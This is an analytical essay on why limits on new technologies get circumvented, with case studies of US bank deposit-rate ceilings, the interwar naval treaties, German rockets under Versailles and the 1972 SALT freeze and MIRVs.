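# Why limits on new technology are circumvented, and what makes them last

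## What counts as a restraint, and how one is circumvented

A technological restraint is a deliberate limit on developing, making or using a technology that someone would otherwise pursue. It can be a law, a treaty or a company's promise. Naval powers agreed in 1922 to cap the tonnage of their warships. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Some restraints have held for decades, and others failed within a few years, often without anyone violating their terms.

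The condition "that someone would otherwise pursue" excludes technologies that were abandoned because they did not work. A carmaker that drops an electric model because the batteries are too weak, for example, has not exercised restraint. Counting such cases would make the historical record of restraint look better than it is. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the same distinction. It collects cases in which an actor could expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. Korzekwa (2023) reports in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the group began with geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

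That definition is too narrow for arms control, where each state holds back mainly so that its rival will too. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. Taken strictly, this would exclude treaties with an expiry date and caps that permit some quantity of the technology. The broader definition includes all of these, but it also includes modest limits whose survival proves little.

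A restraint is circumvented when someone obtains what its makers wanted to prevent, even though it is still in force. It is durable if it still prevents that outcome after the technology and the parties' interests have changed. A law can stay in force without being durable. Congress banned interest on checking accounts in 1933 and repealed the ban only in 2011, but by the 1970s banks had several ways of paying depositors anyway. Writers disagree about how many restraints are durable, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly holds that prohibitions only delay technologies.

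### Five routes around a rule

Most rules count or measure something, such as ship tonnage, missile launchers or the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. This controlled quantity stands in for what the rule-makers care about, which is usually harder to measure. People get round a rule in five ways.

- Violation is doing the forbidden thing, usually in secret: a driver speeds on a road that the police do not patrol.
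- Redesign is changing a product so that it falls just inside the limit: where sheds above ten square metres need a permit, a builder sells one of 9.9.
- Relocation is moving the activity to where the rule does not reach: a family drives across the state line to buy fireworks.
- Substitution is using a technology that the rule does not cover to do the same job: an office blocks one messaging app and the staff move to another.
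- Erosion is technical progress that makes the controlled quantity less necessary, so that an unchanged rule restrains less: a town caps the wattage of shop signs to keep its streets dark, and then LEDs give the same glare for a fraction of the watts.

Distinguishing the routes matters because they call for different remedies. More inspectors will catch violations, but they can do nothing about the 9.9-metre shed, because its builder has obeyed the rule. Erosion can happen without anyone breaking or evading a rule, since the people who improved the LED may never have heard of the town.

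Withdrawing a restraint is different from circumventing it. A government that repeals a speed limit, or a company that announces it no longer stands by a promise, ends the restraint openly. Withdrawal often follows circumvention, because few people still defend a rule that everyone has found a way around.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Edward Kane, an economist at Boston College, described in 1977 how rules and workarounds produce each other, and developed the idea in 1981. He called the pattern the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's scheme in which a thesis and its antithesis resolve into a synthesis, which becomes the next thesis. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane 2011), regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis.

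The cycle starts when a regulator limits something profitable. Firms can still earn the profit if they find another way to it, so they look for a product that closely mimics the restricted one but carries fewer rules. They find one quickly, while the regulator responds late, often only after a crisis, by extending the rules to the new product. The firms then start looking again. Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, says that this cycle never settles and that regulators are always behind.

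Kane says regulators lag because closing a loophole is costly and officials hesitate to do it before they have had time to understand its effects. A government under the rule of law also usually cannot punish avoidance after the fact as though it were evasion, his word for outright disobedience. Kane contrasts this with parents, who can send a child to bed for obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. In the terms above, evasion is violation, and avoidance includes redesign, relocation and substitution.

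One weakness of the scheme is that it fits almost any sequence of events. Any response by firms to a rule counts as avoidance, and any response by officials to those firms counts as re-regulation. Testing the scheme requires a prediction that could fail. One such prediction, which can be tested in American banking, is that the firms a rule constrains most will be the first to circumvent it.

### Ceilings on bank deposit interest

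In 1933 Congress banned interest on checking accounts and told the Federal Reserve to cap the interest that banks paid on savings. Legislators believed that banks had helped cause the bank failures of the Depression by bidding against each other for deposits. The cap, Regulation Q, restrained almost no banks for about thirty years. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) reports that in 1936 Treasury bills paid less than a quarter of one percent, while banks could pay savers up to 2½ percent. Few banks yet wanted to do what the rule forbade, so its survival to 1955 did not show that it could restrain them.

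Then interest rates rose, and by 1966 the Treasury was paying nearly 5 percent on its bills. The Federal Reserve kept raising the ceilings. After one increase let large banks draw money away from the savings and loan associations that financed housing, Congress extended the ceilings to those associations too. For much of the next decade, market rates were well above what a savings account could pay. Large investors could buy Treasury bills instead, but from 1969 the $10,000 minimum purchase kept small savers from doing the same.

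Banks worked around the rules by substituting other benefits for interest and by redesigning accounts. They gave new depositors toasters and umbrellas, and processed checks below cost. Savings banks invented the NOW account, which was legally a savings account but let the holder make payments with something very like a check. *Loopholes And Financial Innovation*, by Cohen and Stephen Kane, describes a later device, the sweep account, which held money as a checking deposit by day and moved it into an interest-bearing account overnight.

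The largest workaround came from outside the banks. A money-market fund pools its investors' cash, buys Treasury bills and other short-term debt, and passes on the interest. Its shares are not bank deposits, so the ceilings did not apply to them, yet most funds let shareholders write checks of $500 or more. The first fund opened to the public in 1972. *Money Market Mutual Funds* (Cook and Duffield, 1979) reports that about 35 funds held just under $4 billion at the end of 1975, and that the total stayed between $3 and $4 billion until late 1977. The funds grew when market rates climbed again. Time's *The Savings Revolution* put them at $117.8 billion and more than 6 million shareholders. *Financial Deregulation* (Wells, 1983), a briefing for Congress, reports that they held over $230 billion in almost 13 million accounts by November 1982.

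Banks and savings institutions wanted the rules extended to their new competitors, the money-market funds. The policy magazine Regulation (1981) reported that they agreed the funds "should be hobbled". Congress instead loosened the rules for banks. In 1980 it had already decided to phase out the savings ceilings by 1986, after consumer groups and President Carter attacked them as unfair to small savers. In October 1982 it let banks offer a federally insured account that paid market rates and was designed to compete directly with the funds. The accounts became available on 14 December 1982. Wells found that by the middle of March 1983 they held almost $319 billion, part of it moved from older accounts at the same institutions. By the end of that month, the money-market funds had shrunk to about $182 billion.

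So the funds lost about a fifth of their money within months after banks were free to match them, and kept the rest. This bears out what Cook and Duffield had argued four years earlier, that the ceilings explained only part of the funds' growth. They noted that companies, which could buy money-market instruments directly, also used the funds because pooling spread risk and cut costs. They expected many individuals to keep using the funds even without Regulation Q.

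For businesses the story had another round. The ban on interest on checking accounts still applied to them, so companies had reason to move their cash into funds, and banks had reason to make sure that the funds were their own. Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds*, studied the type of fund that served such customers. Banks sponsored 0.7 percent of that market in August 1987 and about half of it a decade later, with a peak of more than $600 billion in 2009. Here the prediction could have failed, and it did not: banks that relied more on commercial deposits, and so had more to lose from the ban, were more likely to start a fund. (The researchers had to use deposits that paid no interest as a stand-in, because banks do not report commercial deposits separately.)

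Regulators responded after the collapse of one fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, set off a run on the others in 2008. New rules made banks hold extra liquid assets against their commitments to the funds they sponsored, and Congress repealed the ban on interest. From 2010 to 2013 banks were more likely than other sponsors to close their funds, and by the end of 2016 the banks' share of these funds had fallen to $51 billion. Money also moved into funds that hold government debt, which faced looser rules. Jacewitz and colleagues count both responses as a second round of circumvention, and suggest that stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency, may be the next. The closures do not really fit that label, because a bank that leaves a business a rule has made expensive, and can now pay its customers interest openly, has mostly done what the regulators wanted.

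### Why fast growth matters

Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, attributed the weakening of banking regulation in the 1960s and 1970s to the pace of change. He assumed that bank managers adapt better than agencies do. He argued that when technology and markets change faster and less predictably, firms respond sooner and regulators respond later, until innovation can overwhelm the rules. The history of money-market funds fits this argument. The funds doubled in size about every ten months between late 1977 and November 1982. A presidential commission had recommended gradually lifting the ceilings on savings rates in 1972, but banks didn't get an account that could compete with the funds until ten years later.

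A workaround is worthwhile when its gain exceeds its cost plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 10, the expected penalty is 4 and the workaround costs 24. It isn't worthwhile, because the cost and expected penalty total 28. If technical progress halves the cost twice, to 6, the workaround breaks even. That takes four years if costs halve every two years, and one year if they halve every six months. If officials review the rule every five years, the workaround could break even between reviews in either case.

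| | Cost halves every two years | Cost halves every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Workaround breaks even | after 4 years | after 1 year |
| Time from break-even to the review | 1 year | 4 years |
| Cost of the workaround at the review | 4.2 | 0.02 |
| Net gain from it at the review | 1.8 | 6.0 |

The review comes too late in both cases, but in the slow case officials find a workaround that is barely worth using, while in the fast case they find one that is almost free and that people have relied on for four years. A lawful workaround carries no penalty, so it breaks even sooner, once the cost drops to 10. That takes about two and a half years at the slow rate and under eight months at the fast one.

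Raising the expected penalty to 10 would stop the workaround however little it cost, if the law allowed it. Offering a permitted product that supplies, say, 7 of the 10 units of gain has a similar effect. The workaround then adds only 3, less than the expected penalty of 4, so it is not worthwhile even if it costs nothing. Without the penalty, the same offer only delays the workaround until its cost falls to 3, which takes six years or eighteen months. On this arithmetic, an attractive alternative works best alongside a credible penalty.

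Real cases are less tidy. In the deposit case, the main change was a larger gain from avoidance, because market rates rose faster than the ceilings. The cost of avoidance can also fall. Kane found this with bank capital rules, where cheaper trading and better-understood loopholes made avoidance practical for banks in poorer countries.

Reviewing rules more often may not be enough, for a reason David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in its life, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what needs controlling. By the time the effects are plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Money-market funds followed this pattern. In 1975 Congress could easily have closed the funds, then a $4 billion industry,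 but had little reason to. By 2008, when the danger of a run became unmistakable, they were a large part of the financial system. Kane describes this entrenchment as a kind of squatter's right, because authorities are reluctant to roll back an innovation once it is in wide use.

Writing about AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that with a new technology it is often better to wait and see where problems arise than to rush to close the gap between technology and law. This is good advice while mistakes are still easy to undo, but fast growth shortens that period.

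Every restraint from the naval treaties onward raises the same three questions:

1. By what route did people circumvent it, if they did? A restraint that nobody circumvented may have held, or may have forbidden something that nobody wanted at the time, as Regulation Q did in 1936.
2. What part did innovation play? Some inventions exist because of a rule, some would have come anyway, and many, like the money-market fund, owe something to both.
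3. Did offering something better than a bare prohibition help the restraint to last? The most telling evidence is what people did before and after the better offer arrived, while they still wanted the thing that the rule withheld.

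## Warship limits between the wars, 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were starting a race to build battleships that none of them could easily afford. The United States had set out in 1916 to match the British fleet. Japan was working towards eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, which were as large as battleships but faster and more lightly armoured. Britain would once have outbuilt its rivals, but the First World War had left it nearly bankrupt.

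In November the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building battleships at once and scrap those under construction. According to an account from Kansas State University, the US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, had suggested a much milder plan that would have let the American and British battle fleets grow to 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet to 600,000.

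In February 1922, the three powers signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. The State Department printed the text in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| Total tonnage allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
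| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| All other warships | no cap | no cap | no cap | no cap | no cap |

The treaty also limited individual ships. A new battleship could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. Any smaller warship could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. To prevent relocation, the treaty barred shipyards in the five countries from building oversized warships for foreign customers, and barred the five governments from selling or giving their own warships to another navy.

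Japan's planners had calculated that they needed 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win a war in their own waters, but the treaty gave them 60 percent. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, explains that they accepted this in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of the western Pacific. The ban made it hard for the American fleet to operate near Japan. The ratio was also generous relative to Japan's economy, which was only 18 percent the size of America's.

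### How to weigh a warship

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything on board. The treaty therefore had to specify a standard load. The American delegates objected to including fuel because their ships had to carry enough to fight across the Pacific, and it would have used up more of the allowance on an American ship than on an Italian one that stayed in the Mediterranean. The delegates settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for war, with its ammunition, food and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

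This made the limit fairer but harder to check. No ship ever went to sea in that condition, and the treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments only had to report the standard displacement, length, width and draught (depth in the water) of each new capital ship and carrier. Rivals could estimate a ship's weight from its dimensions, if those were reported accurately. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent by misreporting the draught, and that anything larger would become increasingly obvious.

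Governments did not have to report new ships other than capital ships and carriers. The British Prime Minister gave this answer in 1924 when a member of Parliament asked for the particulars of Japan's naval expansion (Hansard, 1924).

The definition also gave navies a reason to shift weight into categories it didn't count. Some warships had compartments along the hull that held liquid to absorb torpedo blasts. According to Naval Gazing, a navy could keep these dry most of the time and leave the liquid out of the declared figure.

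### Cruisers in place of battleships

Cruisers were fast ships with thin armour that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or raided merchant shipping. Hughes had wanted to cap their total too, but Britain believed it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the other powers would accept. The conference dropped the total and kept only a limit on individual ships, which it based on the British Hawkins class. Navies soon adopted that maximum as their standard size, and people called these ships "treaty cruisers".

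Navies both redesigned their cruisers and used them as substitutes for battleships. Designers fitted the cruisers to the treaty limit, and admirals gave them some of the work of the battleships they could no longer build. Japanese admirals regarded cruisers with 8-inch guns as "semi-capital" ships that could help to offset the 60 percent ratio, according to a documentary history from Aberystwyth University. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, cites the historian Sadao Asada's view that Japan took the world lead in heavy cruisers, with ships that were faster, longer-ranged and more heavily gunned than American ones. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction and the United States had 155,000, according to Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy. Redesign and substitution also followed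 the missile freeze of 1972, which limited launchers but not other features of the missiles.

Navies had built cruisers long before 1922, but the treaty gave designers a new reason to get as much speed, armour and firepower as they could from 10,000 tons. This was difficult, and the designers of the first American treaty cruiser, the Pensacola, saved more weight than they needed to, so she displaced only about 9,100 tons. Japan took the easier course of exceeding the limit, and understated the displacement of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. Hoffman found no sign that the extra weight affected the outcome of any battle. He attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal largely to better tactics, training and weapons.

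Erosion played a smaller part. The treaty forbade navies to change the number, calibre or mounting of the main guns on most existing battleships. As aiming equipment improved, crews could hit targets much further away if their guns could be raised to a steeper angle. The United States at first read the treaty as forbidding modifications to allow this, but later adopted Britain's view that they were permitted. An old battleship could then fight at a longer range without using any more of its navy's tonnage.

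### Battlecruisers that became aircraft carriers

The treaty required the navies to scrap large, partly built ships, but to save money it let each power convert two of them into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, although the normal limit for a carrier was 27,000. The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga.

The treaty permitted these conversions, so they did not circumvent it, except for the last 3,000 tons of each American ship. The US Navy could not make an effective carrier of the Lexington's type on 33,000 tons, so it claimed an extra 3,000 tons under another treaty provision. That provision allowed the tonnage for reconstructing "retained" ships to protect them against aircraft and submarines, so applying it to new conversions stretched its terms. For most of the two ships' careers, the navy listed them at 33,000 tons, with an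 asterisk, though they displaced 36,000. Hoffman counts both as over the limit.

The treaty helped bring carriers into service, and they proved more useful than battleships in the Second World War. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history published by the US Navy, point out that in 1922 most navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had barely used their carrier allowances. A navy that wanted a large new ship therefore had to build a carrier.

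The navies' budget requests suggest that they would not have chosen this themselves. Hoffman found that the American General Board asked for carriers throughout the 1920s but ranked them last and battleship modernisation first. From 1934, as the end of the limits approached, the US Navy always asked for more battleships than carriers, and in one bill it asked for seven battleships and one carrier. Britain and Japan had similar priorities.

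The treaty moved money towards aircraft carriers, which admirals undervalued, but it did not produce the invention, since all three navies already had carriers or were building them. A permitted alternative still needs funding, however, and Congress repeatedly refused to provide it. In 1936 the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier allowance.

### How the London treaty closed the cruiser gap

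The three main powers tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. The United States proposed a total of about 250,000 tons. Britain wanted smaller cruisers, but so many that it needed at least twice that tonnage, and Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) attributes their agreement in London three years later to the embarrassment of Geneva and to the Depression, which had strained every government's finances.

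The London treaty (reproduced on the reference site NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) divided cruisers into two classes by gun size and capped both, along with destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches), number | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
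| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Another clause softened the 60 percent ratio. The United States planned to complete only fifteen heavy cruisers, totaling 150,000 tons, by 1935 and agreed not to finish the next one before 1936. Until then, Japan's 108,400 tons would equal 72 percent of the American total, which was what the Japanese navy had asked for. The powers were due to meet again in 1935, before the ratio fell.

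The treaty closed other gaps too. Governments now had to report most of their smaller warships within a month of starting them and again within a month of completing them. Carriers of less than 10,000 tons, which the Washington definition had left out, now counted against the carrier allowance. Japan had started one, the Ryūjō, in 1929, and it needed several modifications to make it stable. Any of the three powers could exceed its limits if shipbuilding by an outside country threatened it, but it had to tell the other two first, and they could then increase theirs in proportion. The treaty also extended the ban on starting new battleships to the end of 1936.

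The cruiser gap had therefore stayed open for eight years. The review of technical developments scheduled in the Washington treaty would have come even later, eight years after the treaty took effect.

By 1930 Japan had used up its allowance of twelve heavy cruisers, so its next class, the Mogami, had to carry smaller guns. According to Navypedia, a naval reference site, the Japanese naval staff wanted an 8,500-ton ship with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, armour close to a heavy cruiser's, a speed of 37 knots, and gun turrets that could be swapped quickly for 8-inch ones. The builders saved weight by welding the hull, but by 1931 the design had already reached 9,500 tons.

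Japan's four Mogami-class cruisers displaced about 11,000 tons each when completed, nearly 30 percent more than the 8,500 tons Japan had declared. Across the four ships Japan hid about 10,000 tons, a tenth of its whole light cruiser allowance. From 1939 it refitted them with 8-inch guns. This was legal because the treaty had expired, but it gave Japan four more heavy cruisers than the twelve it had agreed to. *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet from the American Division of Naval Intelligence, still listed the official 8,500 tons in October 1942, beside an estimate of 14,000.

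### Why Japan withdrew

Many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio. Costlow reports that on the day Japan agreed to 60 percent, Katō Kanji, a senior naval officer, shouted in tears that for him the war with America started now. Militarists saw the later agreements as further insults, and their anger contributed to political assassinations in Japan. Extending the limits to cruisers may have made matters worse, because Japan's navy had been relying on heavy cruisers to make up for having fewer battleships.

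In December 1934, three years after invading Manchuria, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. At the next conference it proposed abolishing battleships and carriers and giving all three powers equal strength in smaller ships. Britain and the United States refused to change the ratio, and the Japanese delegation left. The limits on total tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936. A further treaty that year limited the size of ships but not of fleets.

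Japan withdrew from the treaty limits before building the battleship Yamato, although people often describe the ship as a case of cheating. At 72,000 tons, she was about twice the old limit. Her designers began work in 1934, but the shipyard did not lay her keel until 1937, when Japan was free to build her. The United States could have built ships as large, but kept to a size that fitted through the Panama Canal.

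The ban on new Pacific bases had persuaded Japan to sign in 1922, and it was still in force when Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) quotes a historian's judgement that the ban gave Japan unchallengeable control of East Asian waters. Japan gave up this advantage to escape the ratio, because the ban was no longer enough for a government that had come to want naval parity and more of China.

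### Whether the treaties delayed the race or redirected it

The United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships under the Washington treaty, including ships still under construction. Britain gave up 591,000 tons and Japan 415,000. The powers scrapped 66 vessels, though most were outdated or unfinished. American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 wartime level.

Much of this would have happened anyway. Congress had already rejected President Wilson's plan for a still larger fleet and cut the navy's budget, and the British cabinet had decided in 1919 to stop building. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who had drawn up the plan for sixteen new ships, said there was no chance of building them and he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. Costlow concludes that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made. To that extent, the tonnage scrapped in 1922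 overstates the restraint, since governments would not have paid for all of those ships.

His conclusion fits 1922 better than the years that followed, when both the Japanese and US navies wanted new battleships but went without them. Japan completed none during the fifteen-year ban, then built the two largest in the world. The US Navy asked for seven as soon as it saw the limits ending.

The ban on new battleships shifted competition to heavy cruisers and submarines, which is why Arms Control Wonk calls it a fiction, but the competition also shrank. In 1927, Japan's modern cruisers, including those under construction, totaled about half the tonnage of the capital ships it had given up, and America's about a fifth. Even if all these cruisers were built in place of battleships, most of the forgone tonnage was not replaced. In 1930 and 1931, when a liberal government enforced the London treaty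 and cut spending, Japanese shipbuilding fell to its lowest level since the First World War.

The limits also restrained the navies that broke them, because a navy that wanted to hide its cheating had to keep it small. Naval Gazing argues that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really displaced 12,000 tons than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns, which Japan could have built if no limit had existed.

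Critics also make the more serious charge that the treaties left Britain and the United States unready for war. Costlow draws on the naval historian John Maurer, who argues that both countries tried to preserve the treaties in the 1930s when they should have been rearming. Maurer says this gave Japan a reason to attack in 1941, before they could catch up. In his memoirs, Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London, blamed the halt in warship building on Congress and the President, who had the public's support, rather than on the treaty.

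The record mostly supports Stimson. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised fewer ships than the treaties allowed, and in 1936 the navy did not plan to reach its treaty strength until 1942. But Costlow also reports that Congress hesitated to pay for new ships partly because it expected the next treaty to scrap them, so the treaties were partly responsible for the shortfall.

### German rockets and the Versailles treaty

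The Versailles treaty, imposed on Germany by the victors in 1919, restricted its heavy artillery and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, but did not mention rockets. In 1936 the German army began to design the rocket that became the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. If the army turned to rockets because the treaty had denied it long-range guns, this would be a case of substitution, in which a ban on one weapon led to a worse one.

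The main evidence is *The German V-2*, a December 1962 talk by Dornberger, the officer who ran the programme. He explained that the army was looking for a superior new weapon that the treaty did not prohibit.

The rest of his account gives the treaty a smaller role. The army began to study rockets in 1929, and its engineers built their first test stand in 1932, but he says they never received a written requirement for a weapon. He links the timing to cheap light metals, oxidisers that people could handle safely, and reliable electronics, which had all become available during the 1920s. Inventors in the United States and Russia, which Versailles did not bind, were working on liquid-fuel rockets at the same time.

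In March 1936, a year after Hitler had openly renounced the treaty's military limits, Dornberger specified the large rocket that became the V-2. He started from the gun that had shelled Paris in the First World War, and asked for a hundred times its explosive and twice its range, or 156 miles. The treaty therefore can't explain why the army built the V-2, though it may help to explain why the army started working on rockets.

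Whether a weapon was legal may also have mattered little to the German armed forces, because they broke the treaty whenever it suited them. In the 1920s the army secretly tested tanks and trained pilots in the Soviet Union. Naval Gazing notes that every German government violated the naval limits to some extent, and in 1935 Hitler began building submarines, which the treaty banned. The army was already hiding tanks, so it could have hidden a long-range gun too. The gap in the treaty probably made rockets a little more attractive when money was short, but the claim that it was a motive rests on one participant's recollection some thirty years later.

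## The missile freeze of 1972 and multiple warheads

On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear forces. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles and had no end date.

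A launcher is the underground silo or submarine tube that fires a missile, and a warhead is the bomb the missile delivers. Early missiles carried one warhead each, so a limit on launchers also limited warheads. That changed with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target.

The two governments counted launchers because satellites could see them, though satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The Interim Agreement relied on satellites and similar means to check compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's or to hide its launchers.

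### What the freeze allowed

Secondary accounts give different ceilings. The treaty text, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces as *SALT I*, gives no number for land-based missiles. It only bars both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers after 1 July 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the existing silos at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. A protocol to the treaty gives the submarine figures.

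| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers (existing silos) | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, in service or being built | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | no limit | no limit |
| Warheads | no limit | no limit |

The United States could go above 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers on land or at sea. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, by the historian Kieninger (2016), gives 1,607 Soviet silos instead of 1,618. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, gives the United States 744 submarine launchers, which contradicts the protocol.

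The treaty allowed both sides to modernise their missiles if they did not enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. It also forbade them to convert silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones. But the two delegations could not agree on what made a missile heavy, so the United States could only announce its own definition.

### How the warheads multiplied

In 1969 the United States had 54 Titan and 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, with one warhead each. (Ten of the Minutemen carried a radio transmitter instead, to broadcast launch orders in a war, so the warheads came to 1,044.) By 1975 the Air Force had replaced 550 of the Minutemen with a new model that could carry three warheads:

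54 + 440 + (550 × 3) = 2,144 warheads on the same 1,054 launchers.

Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, list 308 missiles with up to ten warheads, 360 with up to six and 150 with up to four. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based launchers, which leaves 580 with a single warhead:

(308 × 10) + (360 × 6) + (150 × 4) + 580 = 6,420 warheads.

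An earlier edition of the same dataset, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, gives these totals for the end of each year:

| | 1970 | 1972 | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,646 | 1,668 |
| US missile warheads | 1,900 | 4,028 | 7,040 | 7,870 |
| US warheads including bombers | 4,960 | 7,601 | 10,608 | 11,974 |
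| Soviet missile launchers | 1,678 | 2,050 | 2,388 | 2,378 |
| Soviet missile warheads | 1,648 | 2,005 | 6,912 | 9,292 |
| Soviet warheads including bombers | 2,216 | 2,573 | 7,480 | 10,012 |

From 1972 to 1985 the number of Soviet missile launchers grew by 16 percent, and the number of Soviet missile warheads more than quadrupled. These figures are estimates, and the Soviet warhead estimates are probably a little high because they assume that most missiles carried as many warheads as they could. The Pentagon published lower figures for both countries, such as 9,200 American and 6,000 Soviet warheads at the start of 1980, but they show the same growth.

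### Attempts to ban MIRVs

The negotiators knew about MIRVs. Kieninger's archival study shows that American officials had argued about them for years before the freeze. President Johnson approved the programme in January 1965, as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to add firepower. In January 1967 the State Department proposed a ban on testing any new weapon, which would have covered MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to speed up the programme. They approved a position for arms talks only after the first MIRV test, on 16 August 1968. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not open until November 1969.

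The delay mattered because a ban was practical only before the tests were complete. Satellites and radar could detect a test flight, but once a missile had passed its tests, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it carried. By June 1969 the United States had made seven test flights of land-based missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more within a year.

That spring Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American delegation, drew up a plan called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences. Smith warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". According to his agency, the Soviet Union could have missiles with eight warheads each by 1978, and 400 such missiles could deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against the American silos.

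Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. The United States was losing its lead in the number of missiles, and Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to replace it with a lead in technology. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium on tests meant trusting an unpredictable adversary.

Congress was still pressing for a ban on MIRVs, so the United States proposed one in April 1970. It would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production, with inspectors visiting missile sites. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. Each proposal favored the side that made it. The American ban would have stopped the Soviet Union, which had not tested a MIRV, while letting the United States keep building warheads it had nearly finished testing. Under the Soviet proposal, American production would have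 halted while Soviet engineers caught up, and no one could have checked whether either side was deploying MIRVs.

Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the offer to be refused. The military insisted that a ban needed inspectors, but Kissinger's scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor one without them. The United States finished its tests that summer, and according to Norris and Cochran, the first Minuteman with MIRVs went on alert on 19 August 1970.

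Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a serious offer to limit MIRVs. Its delegation did not raise them in the first talks, in late 1969, and Kissinger later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that it had ignored American hints to do so. His account is hard to reconcile with Kieninger's finding that Nixon had denied the American delegation authority to explore Soviet views on MIRVs. Kissinger gave two other reasons for going ahead with MIRVs. They were the only new offensive programme with funding, and his colleagues doubted that Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. He conceded that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach".

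He had begun to worry much earlier. In June 1972 he assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement, but by March 1973, with the Soviet Union about to test its own MIRVs, he was saying privately that even equal numbers would produce "a first strike world again".

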